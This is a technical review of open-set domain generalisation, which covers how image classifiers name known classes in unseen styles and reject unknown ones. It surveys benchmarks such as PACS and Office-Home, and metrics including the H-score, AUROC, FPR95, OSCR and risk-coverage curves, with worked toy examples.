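# Safe domain generalisation under category shift: recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones in unseen domains

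## Recognising known classes and refusing new ones in an unseen domain

Open-set domain generalisation is a machine learning problem that researchers study mainly on images. A model learns to name a fixed list of object classes from one or a few kinds of pictures, such as photographs or cartoons. In use, it receives another kind of picture, and some of these show objects that were never on the list. It should still name the objects it learned and answer "unknown" for the others. Researchers usually cite self-driving cars and medicine as reasons to study the problem. Weather and lighting change how familiar objects on the road look, and new objects appear there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Decision Boundaries*, add that some diseases are too rare for anyone to collect training images.

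The PACS dataset of 9,991 images is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. A domain is a source of images with its own look. All four contain the same seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Activate and Reject* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tests its method, ART, with the first four classes as known and the other three as unknown. Suppose a model is trained only on cartoons of the four known classes. It should label a painted dog "dog", although training included no paintings, and a painted horse "unknown". An ordinary classifier cannot answer "unknown", so it will assign the horse to one of the four known classes, possibly with high confidence.

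### From a picture to an answer

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Neural networks do this in two stages. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector, the embedding, and successful training places images of the same class near one another in the space of embeddings. The last layer then turns the embedding into one raw score per class, the logit. Finally the softmax function converts the logits l into probabilities that add up to one. For class j,

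pⱼ = exp(lⱼ) / Σₖ exp(lₖ),

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when p is close to one. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Most groups start with a backbone such as ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, rather than with random weights, and continue its training on their own source images.

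Suppose the painted horse produces logits of 3 for dog, 2 for giraffe, 1 for elephant and 0 for guitar. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to all four changes nothing. A horse that scores poorly on every class can therefore get the same probabilities as a dog that scores well on every class, if the gaps are equal. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes and cannot assign any to "none of these".

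There are two common ways to let a network refuse. Chung, Yoo and Kwak (2023), in *Open Domain Generalization with a Single Network by Regularization Exploiting Pre-trained Features*, set a threshold and answer "unknown" if the highest probability falls below it. The horse above counts as unknown at a threshold of 70 per cent but as a dog at 60 per cent, so the answer depends on a number that someone has to choose without having seen the new domain. Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, instead use K + 1 outputs for K known classes, and the additional one stands for "unknown". This removes the threshold, but the additional output has to be trained on examples, and in open-set domain generalisation there are no examples of unknown classes to train it on.

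### Domain shift, category shift and the formal task

Domain shift is a change in how the inputs look between training and test while the classes stay the same. Category shift here means that classes absent from training appear at test time. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) makes the same distinction but uses the terms covariate shift, for changes such as image style, and semantic shift, for changes in the labels. For the model trained on cartoons, a painted dog is an example of domain shift alone, a cartoon horse of category shift alone, and a painted horse of both.

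The formal statement by Chen and colleagues runs as follows. The source domain is a set of labelled images (xᵢ, yᵢ), and every label belongs to the source label set Cₛ. Images in the target domain have labels from a larger set Cₜ, with Cₛ ⊂ Cₜ. The classes in Cₜ but not in Cₛ are the unknown classes. From the source images alone, the task is to find a function f that takes any target image x with true label y and returns

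- f(x) = y, if y belongs to Cₛ;
- f(x) = "unknown", if it does not.

A model therefore has |Cₛ| + 1 possible answers, or five in the PACS example. The fifth covers horses, houses and people, and telling them apart does not improve a model's score. Training cannot use any target images, labelled or unlabelled.

Chen and colleagues describe the shift between domains as a change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. This does not fit the PACS example well, because a picture of a dog is a dog in every style, while the distribution of the images changes. The survey's term "covariate shift" describes this better.

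Category shift can also take other forms. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a survey of a neighbouring field, lists an open-set case (Cₛ ⊂ Cₜ), a partial-set case in which the target lacks some source classes (Cₛ ⊃ Cₜ), and a universal case in which each domain has classes the other lacks. Methods fail differently depending on which label sets they assume. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across domains, methods that assume identical label sets force new objects into known categories, open-set methods are sensitive to their thresholds, and universal methods accumulate errors as they estimate which classes the two domains share. Open-set domain generalisation normally assumes the open-set case, though some experiments also leave known classes out of the target.

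### Neighbouring problems

Several older research problems overlap with this one. The table combines comparisons from Chen and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2023).

| Setting | Data in training | Shift at test time | What may change at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source images | Domain | Nothing |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled source images | Category | Nothing |
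| Out-of-distribution detection | Labelled source images | Category | Nothing |
| Open-set domain adaptation | Labelled source images and unlabelled target images | Domain and category | Nothing |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled source images | Domain | Weights or predictions |
| Open-set domain generalisation | Labelled source images | Domain and category | Nothing |
| Domain generalisation under category shift (DGCS) | Labelled source images | Domain and category | Predictions only |

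Plain domain generalisation arose because data from the target domain are often unavailable when a model is trained, according to the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021). It addresses recognising a known class in a new domain, such as a dog in a painting, but not rejecting a class absent from training, such as a horse in a painting.

Open-set recognition has the same two goals as open-set domain generalisation. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes them as classifying samples into the known categories and detecting and rejecting the unknown ones. But in open-set recognition the training and test images come from the same domain, so if a model were trained on cartoons, a horse from an unknown class would also be a cartoon. Out-of-distribution detection only decides whether an input is novel, and does not name the class of the inputs it accepts. Its name can also cause confusion,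 because every painting is out of distribution for a model trained on cartoons, even a painting of a dog, which is a known class. Flagging that painting fits the literal meaning of out-of-distribution detection but is an error in open-set domain generalisation.

Open-set domain adaptation allows training on target data, which helps considerably. Saito and colleagues train the network on unlabelled target images that include unknown classes. They push the classifier to give each target image a probability of 0.5 for "unknown", while the feature extractor learns to move that probability away from 0.5 in either direction. Images that resemble the source classes can then receive a lower probability, and the rest a higher one. In PACS, for example, the painted horses would help to shape the embedding before the model was tested on them. Chen and colleagues therefore treat this setting as an upper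 bound on what a model without target data should achieve.

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model, or its predictions, using the unlabelled inputs that arrive after deployment. Its usual methods assume that all of these inputs belong to known classes. Tent, a widely used method, lowers the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident. This may help when the model labels a painted dog as a dog with low confidence, but it can also reinforce the error when the model gives that label to a painted horse, whose class is unknown to it.

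### Four names for closely related problems

The literature uses at least four names for the combined problem, which obscure real differences between versions of it. Shu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning*, introduced "open domain generalisation" for several source domains that need not contain the same classes. In their PACS experiment, one source has guitars, dogs and elephants, another has horses, dogs and giraffes, and the third has houses, elephants and giraffes. The target has all seven classes, so only persons are unknown. This arrangement adds a difficulty that the other versions lack, because the model sees guitars in only one style and has less chance to learn what they look like regardless of style. On Office-Home, a larger dataset, Shu and colleagues found much lower accuracy for classes present in one source domain than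 for those in two or three.

Wang and colleagues define "open-set domain generalisation" with several source domains that all share one label set. They keep that definition in an extended version of the work, *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). ART's version, "domain generalisation under category shift" (DGCS), has a single source domain and lets the system correct its predictions at test time while the weights stay fixed. *CODA*, by the same group in the same year (Chen, Tang and colleagues), calls its version "open test-time domain generalisation" and also updates the weights, using batches of unlabelled target images.

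| Name | Source domains | Do the sources share their classes? | Adjustment at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open domain generalisation | Several | Not necessarily | None |
| Open-set domain generalisation | Several | Yes | None |
| Domain generalisation under category shift | One | Does not arise | Predictions |
| Open test-time domain generalisation | One | Does not arise | Weights |

Papers use these terms more loosely than the table does. Wang and colleagues cite Shu's paper as the origin of "open-set domain generalisation", although its source domains have different classes. They use "open-set single domain generalisation" only for work with one source domain, while Chen and colleagues call the same work "open-set domain generalisation". Readers have to check a paper's source domains and test procedure to know which problem it solves, because the title is not enough. "Open-set domain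 generalisation" is best used as the name for the whole family of problems.

It is debatable whether adjusting a model at test time still counts as "generalisation", since a domain stops being unseen once the system learns from its images. The argument for allowing it is based on the adaptivity gap. The classifier that does best on source and target together will generally do worse on the target than one fitted to the target alone, so a model that never adjusts loses some accuracy. The practical argument against it is that the system needs a stream of target inputs, and its answer to one image can depend on earlier images.

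### Datasets and the leave-one-domain-out protocol

Almost all experiments use collections that researchers had assembled earlier for domain generalisation or domain adaptation.

- PACS has seven classes in four styles, from photographs to sketches.
- Office-Home has about 15,500 images of 65 classes of office and household objects, in four domains: artistic, clip art, product and real-world.
- Office-31 has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: pictures from Amazon, from a DSLR camera and from a webcam.
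- Digits joins several sets of images of the numerals 0 to 9, which differ in background, style and colour. Chen and colleagues list five (MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN, USPS and SYN), though their text counts four; the variant Digits-DG leaves out USPS.
- VLCS joins four collections of photographs (Pascal VOC, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN) with five classes in common, so its domains differ in how people chose and framed the pictures.
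- DomainNet is far larger, with 345 classes in six domains; Shu and colleagues test on its clip art, real, painting and sketch images.

None of these collections came with unknown classes. Researchers create them by withholding some classes from training and relabelling them "unknown" in the target domain. The withheld classes differ between studies. Horse, for example, is an unknown class for ART's model but a known class in the PACS experiments of both Shu and Wang. Wang and colleagues name two conditions that a dataset should meet. Ordinary domain generalisation should already succeed on it, so that low confidence reflects a reasoned rejection rather than poor recognition of the known classes. Each image should also show only one thing. If a picture labelled "dog" also contains a cat, and "dog" is an unknown class while "cat" is known, a model that answers "cat" is marked wrong even though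 its answer is defensible.

"Unknown" is also relative to the source labels. Most of these experiments start from backbones pretrained on ImageNet, which includes photographs of horses. The painted horse's class has no labelled examples in the source domain, but it does appear in the pretraining data. Results on such benchmarks may therefore not carry over to objects that are absent from both.

With several source domains, the standard procedure is the leave-one-domain-out protocol. The experimenter trains and validates on all domains but one, tests on the remaining domain (the target), and repeats this until each domain has been the target once. PACS requires four runs. In one, the model trains on photographs, cartoons and sketches and is tested on paintings. In Wang's version, the validation images contain no unknown classes, and the experimenters pick the final model by its accuracy on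 known classes, so information about the unknown classes does not influence the choice. Single-source experiments train on one domain and test on the others, as in the cartoon example.

### What "safe" means here

Safety in this literature means rejecting unknown classes instead of misnaming them. ART has "safe domain generalization" in its full title and discusses safe deployment in driving and diagnosis in its introduction, but Chen and colleagues report only the share of known objects that the model names correctly, the share of unknown objects that it rejects, and the H-score, which combines the two. These measures do not weigh mistakes by their consequences, so mistaking a person for a guitar counts the same as mistaking a house for a guitar. The research problem also does not cover what a car or a clinic should do after the model rejects an object.

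Nor does the word carry a formal guarantee. Neither ART nor CODA comes with a bound on how often the model will accept an unknown object in a new domain, and Chen and colleagues concede in *CODA* that earlier test-time methods offer no guarantee for any specific domain, especially one far from the source. The nearest thing to a theoretical assurance is an inequality that Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Finer the Better*, state for several source domains:

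target error ≤ weighted source error + (γ + ρ)/2 + λ + π × open-space risk

Here γ is the distance from the target images to the nearest mixture of the source domains, and ρ is the largest distance between any two such mixtures. The term λ is the ideal joint risk, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on the target and that nearest mixture. The last term is the open-space risk, the rate at which target inputs from unknown classes receive a known label, multiplied by π, the share of target inputs that belong to those classes.

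A developer can estimate the source error and ρ before deployment, but the other quantities require target images, target labels or both. One of them is the open-space risk, which is the failure that any promise of safety would have to rule out, yet the bound takes it as an input. The bound is useful for seeing where errors come from, but a developer cannot calculate it for the cartoon model before the first paintings arrive.

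## How the safety of rejection is measured

A tester with labelled images from the target domain can estimate open-space risk directly by counting the unknown-class images that the model assigned to a known class. Research papers usually report the number of unknown-class images that the model rejected, combined with a score for the known classes. The ranking of models depends heavily on how the two are combined.

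### Known accuracy, unknown accuracy and the H-score

Known accuracy, a, is the share of known-class inputs that the model accepts and names correctly. Calling a painted dog a giraffe lowers it as much as rejecting the dog does. Unknown accuracy, b, is the share of unknown-class inputs that the model rejects, so open-space risk is 1 − b. Some tables also list closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class inputs named correctly when the model cannot reject any. The "Acc" column in the tables of Wang and colleagues is closed-set accuracy, so readers cannot recompute the H-scores from it.

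A model that rejects everything has an unknown accuracy of 100 per cent, and one that rejects nothing may have an excellent known accuracy, so a single figure has to cover both. Studies of open-set domain adaptation used to treat "unknown" as one more class and average the accuracy over all K + 1 classes:

OS = K/(K + 1) × a + 1/(K + 1) × b.

Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, showed that a plain average of accuracy over classes, with all unknown classes counted as one, can hide a failure to reject. A model that names ten known classes perfectly and never rejects anything scores 90.9 per cent, and the unknown class counts for less as the number of known classes grows. When they reran UAN, an earlier adaptation method, on Office-Home with 25 known classes, it named 75.2 per cent of the known images correctly and rejected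 practically none of the unknown ones. Their own method, ROS, named 61.6 per cent of the known images correctly and rejected 72.4 per cent of the unknown ones. Yet the plain average is about 72 per cent for UAN and 62 per cent for ROS.

Fu, Cao and colleagues, in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*, made the same complaint in the same year, and both groups proposed the harmonic mean instead. Bucci's group called it HOS and Fu's called it the H-score, the name that open-set domain generalisation has kept:

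H = 2ab / (a + b).

The H-score is zero if accuracy on either known or unknown classes is zero. On Office-Home, ROS has an H-score of 66.2 and UAN 0.1. For given accuracies, the H-score does not depend on the number of known classes. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model with 80 per cent accuracy on known classes and 50 per cent on unknown ones. Its plain average, which counts all unknown classes as one class, is 74 with four known classes and almost 79 with twenty, while its H-score is 61.5 in both cases.

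An ordinary mean of the two accuracies would also remove the dependence on K, but a model that rejects everything would still score 50. If m is this mean and each accuracy lies d points away from it, then H = m − d²/m, so the penalty grows with the square of the gap. The two versions of H differ slightly in that Bucci and colleagues average known accuracy class by class, whereas Fu and colleagues compute it over all known images. This changes the results when some classes have many more images than others.

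### Two models with an H-score of 72

*Recall and Refine* (2024), a paper on open-set adaptation, describes the harmonic score (H-score) as comprehensive because it gives equal weight to recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones. But equal weighting is a choice, and it can hide large differences between models. A model with a known accuracy of 90 per cent and an unknown accuracy of 60 per cent has an H-score of 72, as does a model with 72 per cent for both. These two models and a third that never rejects can be compared on 1,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to unknown classes.

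| Known/unknown accuracy | H-score | Known inputs mishandled (of 900) | Unknown inputs accepted (of 100) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/60 | 72 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 72/72 | 72 | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| 95/0 | 0 | 45 | 100 | 145 |

The 72/72 model accepts 12 fewer unknown objects than the 90/60 model but mishandles 162 more known ones. It is the better choice only if accepting an unknown object does more than 13.5 times as much harm as mishandling a known one. That is quite possible for a car that slows down needlessly when it rejects a known object and hits something when it accepts an unknown one, but not for a program that sorts holiday pictures.

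The break-even ratio also depends on how common unknown objects are. If π is their share of all inputs, the ratio for these two models is 1.5 × (1 − π)/π. It is 1.5 when half of the inputs are unknown and almost 150 when one in a hundred is. The H-score ignores both π and how serious each kind of error is. This is convenient for comparing methods on benchmarks, where the share of unknown images depends only on which classes the experimenters withheld, but the H-score is not enough to choose which of two models to deploy. The total number of errors is not enough either, since the model that never rejects makes only 15 more errors than the 90/60 model and far fewer than the 72/72 model.

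Known accuracy also combines two different failures, rejecting a known input and giving it the wrong known label. A person may need to check a rejected dog image, while a dog labelled "guitar" passes as a confident answer. The 90 known inputs that the 90/60 model mishandles could all be rejected or all be mislabelled.

The results for ART include a real example. On Office-Home, Chen and colleagues report accuracies of 58.8 and 69.8 per cent before ART's test-time step, and 64.3 and 65.3 per cent after it. The H-score rises from 63.7 to 64.8, yet the share of unknown objects that the model accepts also rises, from 30.2 to 34.7 per cent. On Digits, too, the H-score improves while unknown accuracy falls, though on PACS and Office-31 both improve. Someone worried mainly about accepted unknowns would switch the step off for Office-Home. (For object detection the same group adds two measures of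 the damage from unknown objects, Wilderness Impact and absolute open-set error.)

### Thresholds chosen in the wrong domain

When a model rejects inputs that score below a threshold, its accuracy on both known and unknown classes depends on that threshold. Fu and colleagues plotted both accuracies and found that as the threshold rises, the model rejects more unknown objects but also more known ones. An H-score therefore describes a model at one threshold and depends on how that threshold was chosen.

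In open-set domain generalisation, the rejection threshold can only be set from source data. Suppose that cartoon dogs in the source data usually score around 0.9 and a developer sets the threshold at 0.7. If painted dogs score around 0.6 because the style is unfamiliar, the model will reject most of them, even if it would have classified every one correctly. Unknown objects in the new style can also score above the threshold, and the model will then accept them as known.

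Wang and colleagues plotted the H-score against the threshold on PACS, separately for the source and target domains. The two curves peaked at different thresholds. With photographs or sketches as the target, the threshold that was best on the source domains gave a poor H-score on the target. In practice, developers could not plot even the source curve, because it requires images of unknown classes, which they do not have.

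Some PACS results in the same study show how much the choice of threshold can matter. They include SWAD, a method for plain domain generalisation, and ERM, which is ordinary training on the pooled source images. Averaged over the four targets with a ResNet-50 backbone, SWAD has a lower H-score than ERM (71.6 against 77.2) but does better on OSCR, a measure that covers all thresholds (82.2 against 80.0). Most likely, SWAD is better at separating correctly classified known objects from unknown ones, but the preset threshold suits its scores badly.

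In contrast, Fu and colleagues found that their H-score changed little between thresholds of 0.45 and 0.60 on one Office-31 task. This evidence is limited because their method trains on unlabelled images from the target domain, which open-set domain generalisation forbids, and the result covers only one pair of domains.

Methods with access to target data have used other rules. *OVANet*, a method for universal domain adaptation, lists several from earlier methods. One rejects half of the target data, one derives the threshold from the number of classes, and others tune it on validation data. Rejecting half is a guess about how common unknown objects are. If only 100 of 1,000 inputs were unknown, this rule would reject at least 400 known objects. More generally, *OpenAUC* (2022) points out that the best threshold changes with the share of unknown inputs, which nobody knows during training.

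### Ranking inputs: AUROC and the 95 per cent measure

One way to avoid the problem is to try every threshold, which requires only a score for each input. The table below illustrates the calculation with eight paintings, four from known classes and four from unknown ones, in order of the score that a model trained on cartoons might give them. The last four columns give the result of setting the threshold at each row's score, so that the model accepts that painting and all those above it.

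| Score | Painting | Label given | Known accepted | Known accepted and correctly named | Unknown accepted | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Dog | Dog | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 40 |
| 0.90 | Giraffe | Dog | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 40 |
| 0.80 | Horse (unknown) | Dog | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | Guitar | Guitar | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 60 |
| 0.65 | Person (unknown) | Guitar | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 |
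| 0.60 | Elephant | Elephant | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 60 |
| 0.50 | House (unknown) | Elephant | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 37.5 |
| 0.40 | Horse (unknown) | Giraffe | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The H-score ranges from 0 to 60 for the same model. It reaches its maximum twice, at 0.75 with one accepted unknown and at 0.60 with two.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known inputs accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of unknown inputs accepted (the false positive rate). As we go down the list, each known painting moves the curve up by a quarter, and each unknown one moves it right by a quarter. The area under the curve consists of four strips, one for each unknown painting. Each strip is 1/4 wide, and their heights are 2/4, 3/4, 4/4 and 4/4, so the area is 13/16, or 0.81.

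AUROC is also the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. In the example, there are 16 ways to pair a known painting with an unknown one, and the known painting scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random scores, and it does not depend on any threshold or on the share of unknown inputs.

The false positive rate at 95 per cent true positives, often written FPR95, is taken from one point on the curve. The tester lowers the threshold until the model accepts 95 per cent of the known inputs, then records the share of unknown inputs it also accepts. A lower share is better. With only four known paintings, reaching 95 per cent means accepting all four. The threshold has to drop to 0.60, where the model also accepts two of the four unknown paintings, so the FPR95 is 50 per cent.

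FPR95 measures safety more directly than AUROC, because it fixes the rate at which the model rejects known objects and then measures how often it accepts unknown ones. But the tester needs the labels of the target images to find the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known objects. A developer who has only cartoons cannot set that threshold for paintings, and one that accepts 95 per cent of cartoon dogs may accept far fewer painted ones. A published FPR95 for an unseen domain therefore describes what the model could have achieved with the right threshold.

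*Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2023) also reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, and recommends it over AUROC when one group of inputs is much larger than the other. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are actually unknown, or of accepted inputs that are actually known, so AUPR, unlike AUROC, changes with the share of unknown inputs.

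### OSCR: only correct names count

The model in the example called the painted giraffe a dog, with a score of 0.90. This counts as a success under AUROC and FPR95, because the giraffe is a known class and the model accepted it. Both measures would stay the same even if the model misnamed every painting it accepted. Most papers therefore report closed-set accuracy next to AUROC, but the two together still do not show which known inputs the model misnames.

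The open-set classification rate (OSCR) fixes this by changing the curve's vertical axis to the share of known inputs that the model both accepts and names correctly, which is known accuracy as defined above. The horizontal axis is still the share of unknown inputs accepted. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced OSCR. According to *OpenAUC*, it adapts a curve from face recognition, where a system must both detect that a face is in its database and attach the right name.

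On the toy list, the giraffe no longer raises the curve. The four strips now have heights of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so the area is 9/16, or 0.56, compared with an AUROC of 0.81. This area is the share of known–unknown pairs in which the model names the known painting correctly and ranks it above the unknown one. *OpenAUC* proves that the area always equals the probability that a random pair meets both conditions, so it can never exceed closed-set accuracy, which is 0.75 here.

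A small change to the example shows why reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side is not enough. If the model instead names the giraffe correctly and misnames the elephant, which scores only 0.60, closed-set accuracy is still 3/4 and AUROC is still 13/16. But OSCR rises to 11/16, or 0.69, because a moderately strict threshold now removes the error. *OpenAUC* states more generally that for any model short of perfection on both figures, there is a worse model with the same combined score, whether accuracy and AUROC are added or multiplied.

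Drawing an OSCR curve requires a score that ranks the inputs. A classifier that gives only a hard "unknown" answer has one known accuracy and one unknown accuracy, so it yields a single point and no area under a curve. Wang and colleagues leave OSCR blank for two such methods, OpenMax and One Ring, because each has its own output for "unknown" and needs no threshold. This is stricter than necessary, since an extra output normally produces a probability that a tester could use to rank the inputs. A system whose final answer comes from a chain of yes-or-no rules, as in ART's test-time step, lacks such a score, and Chen and colleagues report H-scores for classification but no OSCR. A hard classifier can still be compared fairly with another model at one point. If it accepts 30 per cent of the unknown inputs, the tester can compare its known accuracy with the point on the other model's OSCR curve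 where that model also accepts 30 per cent.

OSCR also has a weakness as a measure of safety, because its area includes thresholds that no careful operator would use. In the toy example, two thirds of the area lies to the right of the midpoint, where the model accepts more than half of the unknown paintings. Two models with equal OSCR can differ sharply at the left edge, where they accept very few unknowns. For a safety case, the height of the curve at, say, 1 or 5 per cent accepted unknowns would be more useful than the whole area, provided the test set contains enough unknown images to measure such small rates.

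### Risk and coverage

Research on selective classification, which studies classifiers that may abstain, uses a different pair of measures. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the model accepts. Selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. Accepting an unknown is always an error, so it counts towards selective risk in the same way as accepting a known-class input and mislabelling it.

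As the model accepts more paintings, working down the toy list, its selective risk is 0, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50, 57 and 63 per cent. At the last value, it has accepted all eight paintings and got five wrong. The average of these values, about 0.50, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) recommended AURC as a common measure for research areas that had each tested their own kind of failure. Users need to know whether an answer is wrong more than whether a new style or a new class caused the error.

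Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, objected that AURC gives too much weight to errors with high scores. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs, which is tiny near the top of the list. The misnamed giraffe in second place accounts for 43 per cent of the toy AURC, although it is only one of five errors, and it counts almost 14 times as much as the horse at the bottom. The paper's alternative divides by all inputs. The values then run from 0 to 5/8, with an average of 0.31, and the giraffe counts seven times as much as the last horse. This version measures the rate of undetected errors per input received, averaged over all thresholds.

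The two models with an H-score of 72 differ in selective risk. On the same 1,000 inputs with 100 unknowns, if the 90/60 model refuses all the known objects it mishandles, it accepts 850 inputs and gets 40 wrong, a risk of 4.7 per cent. If it misnames them all instead, it accepts 940 and gets 130 wrong, or 13.8 per cent. For the 72/72 model, the corresponding figures are 4.1 and 30.2 per cent. The 72/72 model is therefore slightly safer per accepted answer if both models refuse the known objects they mishandle, but much more dangerous if both misname them.

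Selective risk depends on the share of unknown inputs. With 500 unknowns among the 1,000 inputs, the risk of the 90/60 model rises from 4.7 to 30.8 per cent, even if it rejects every known object that it would misclassify. A benchmark that withholds 50 of 65 classes will therefore produce much higher risks than one that withholds a single class, for reasons unrelated to the model. This makes AURC and its successor worse than OSCR for ranking methods across benchmarks. For a developer who can estimate how often unknown objects appear, selective risk at a chosen coverage is the best measure, because it shows how far to trust an accepted label.

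Papers could serve both purposes by publishing three rates at a stated threshold: known accuracy a, the share m of known inputs that the model accepts under a wrong name, and the share u of unknown inputs that it accepts. For any assumed share π of unknown inputs,

selective risk = [(1 − π)m + πu] / [(1 − π)(a + m) + πu].

Readers could then use their own π and weight m and u differently. ART's main classification table gives a and b, and u can be calculated from b, but m is missing.

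Another practical advantage of coverage is that an operator can measure it in the new domain without labels, by counting how often the model refuses. Selective risk requires labels. If coverage falls from 90 to 60 per cent when the first paintings arrive, the operator learns that something has changed, but not whether the paintings include many horses or the model no longer recognises dogs.

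## Why generalising to new domains and rejecting new classes conflict

When coverage falls in a new domain, the cause is ambiguous, and the model has to resolve the same ambiguity for every image. Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024) point out in *Feature-Space Semantic Invariance* that, as a result, unknown objects in a familiar style are hard to detect and known objects in a new style are easily mistaken for unknown ones.

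### The argument and its premises

Consider a model trained on photographs of several classes, including dogs but not wolves. The argument that its two tasks conflict has three premises.

1. Generalisation requires the same answer when only an object's appearance changes. A pencil sketch of a dog has no colour and little texture, but the answer should still be "dog".
2. Rejection requires a signal that an input belongs to no known class. Training provides no unknown examples, so most methods measure how unusual the input is compared with the training data. Typical signs are a low highest probability or a large distance from the training embeddings.
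3. A new domain makes known objects unusual as well.

The model therefore has to use a single signal to decide whether to reject an unusual input because its class is new or accept it because only its style is new.

Suppose the model gives a photograph of a wolf a familiarity score of 0.8, because it closely resembles the photographs of dogs, and gives a sketch of a dog a score of 0.5. No threshold can accept the dog and reject the wolf, because the wolf scores higher than the dog. A threshold below 0.5 accepts both images, one above 0.8 rejects both, and one in between accepts only the wolf.

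Each premise has limits. The first assumes a clear line between appearance and class, but where that line runs depends partly on the known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with only two classes, dog and vehicle. The classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual member of the dog class. Fur and ear shape also help distinguish a wolf from a dog, so a model that learns to ignore too much of an object's appearance loses the evidence it needs to reject unknown classes.

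The second premise describes common practice, not a necessity. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new classes and new appearances as two independent axes, each with its own detector. One detector would flag a bicycle if bicycles were not among the training classes, and the other would flag a night-time scene if the training images were all taken by day. If a model could measure the two axes separately, the conflict would disappear. How well a model can do this when trained only on source images is an empirical question.

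The third premise holds more strongly in some cases than in others. A slightly blurred dog, the example in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), is less unusual than a sketched one. In the standard benchmarks, the unknown objects also appear in the new style. A sketched wolf will probably score lower than a sketched dog, so a suitable threshold may exist, but a developer who has only photographs cannot find it. The conflict is therefore milder when all inputs come from one new domain than when inputs mix familiar and new styles.

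### Both failures in ART's results

Chen and colleagues report both failures in their results for other methods. On Digits, they train the model on the numerals 0 to 4 from MNIST and test it on all ten numerals in other styles. With ordinary training, the model accepts nearly everything, and its accuracy is 56.4 per cent on known classes but only 13.0 per cent on unknown ones. A maximum-softmax-probability (MSP) detector, which rejects inputs whose highest probability is too low, reaches 87.1 per cent on unknown classes but only 17.2 per cent on known ones, because it rejects most of the numerals it was trained on.

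The table gives known and unknown accuracy on all four datasets. The last column is a calculated baseline, the known accuracy the ordinary classifier would have left if it rejected enough additional inputs at random to match the detector's unknown accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MSP detector | Known accuracy with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 56.4 / 13.0 | 17.2 / 87.1 | 8.4 |
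| PACS | 52.3 / 27.0 | 38.9 / 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.9 / 23.7 | 52.7 / 75.6 | 21.4 |
| Office-31 | 85.1 / 27.0 | 49.7 / 89.2 | 12.6 |

The detector beats random rejection on all four datasets, so the highest probability carries some information about class. But its advantage is only 9 points on Digits and 12 on PACS, compared with 31 on Office-Home and 37 on Office-31. The domains of Digits and PACS differ drastically in style, while those of Office-31 are all photographs. This pattern fits the third premise, but four datasets are weak evidence. The comparison also assumes that both methods start from similar networks.

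### What detectors respond to

Older tests of out-of-distribution detection could not reveal the conflict, because they either contained no known objects in a new style or treated such objects as unknown. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed a test that counts them as known. This full-spectrum test uses four groups of images: known classes as in training, known classes with a changed appearance, unknown classes that resemble the training data ("near") and unknown classes that look very different ("far"). A good detector gives high scores to the first two groups and low scores to the last two.

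In the digits benchmark, the network trains on MNIST, and the known classes also appear in a different style as house numbers from SVHN and scanned numerals from USPS. FashionMNIST, one of the near sets of unknown classes, shows clothing against a background like MNIST's. MSP separates MNIST numerals from this clothing with an AUROC of 99.4 when only MNIST counts as known. The AUROC falls to 39.7, worse than random scores would give, when the SVHN and USPS images also count as known.

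Because AUROC averages over pairs of known and unknown images, it can be estimated for the restyled numerals alone, which make up 78 per cent of the known images. If the benchmark pools all images, a restyled numeral scores higher than a piece of clothing in only about 23 per cent of pairs. The detector has learned what MNIST images look like, and clothing in MNIST's style resembles them more than a house number does.

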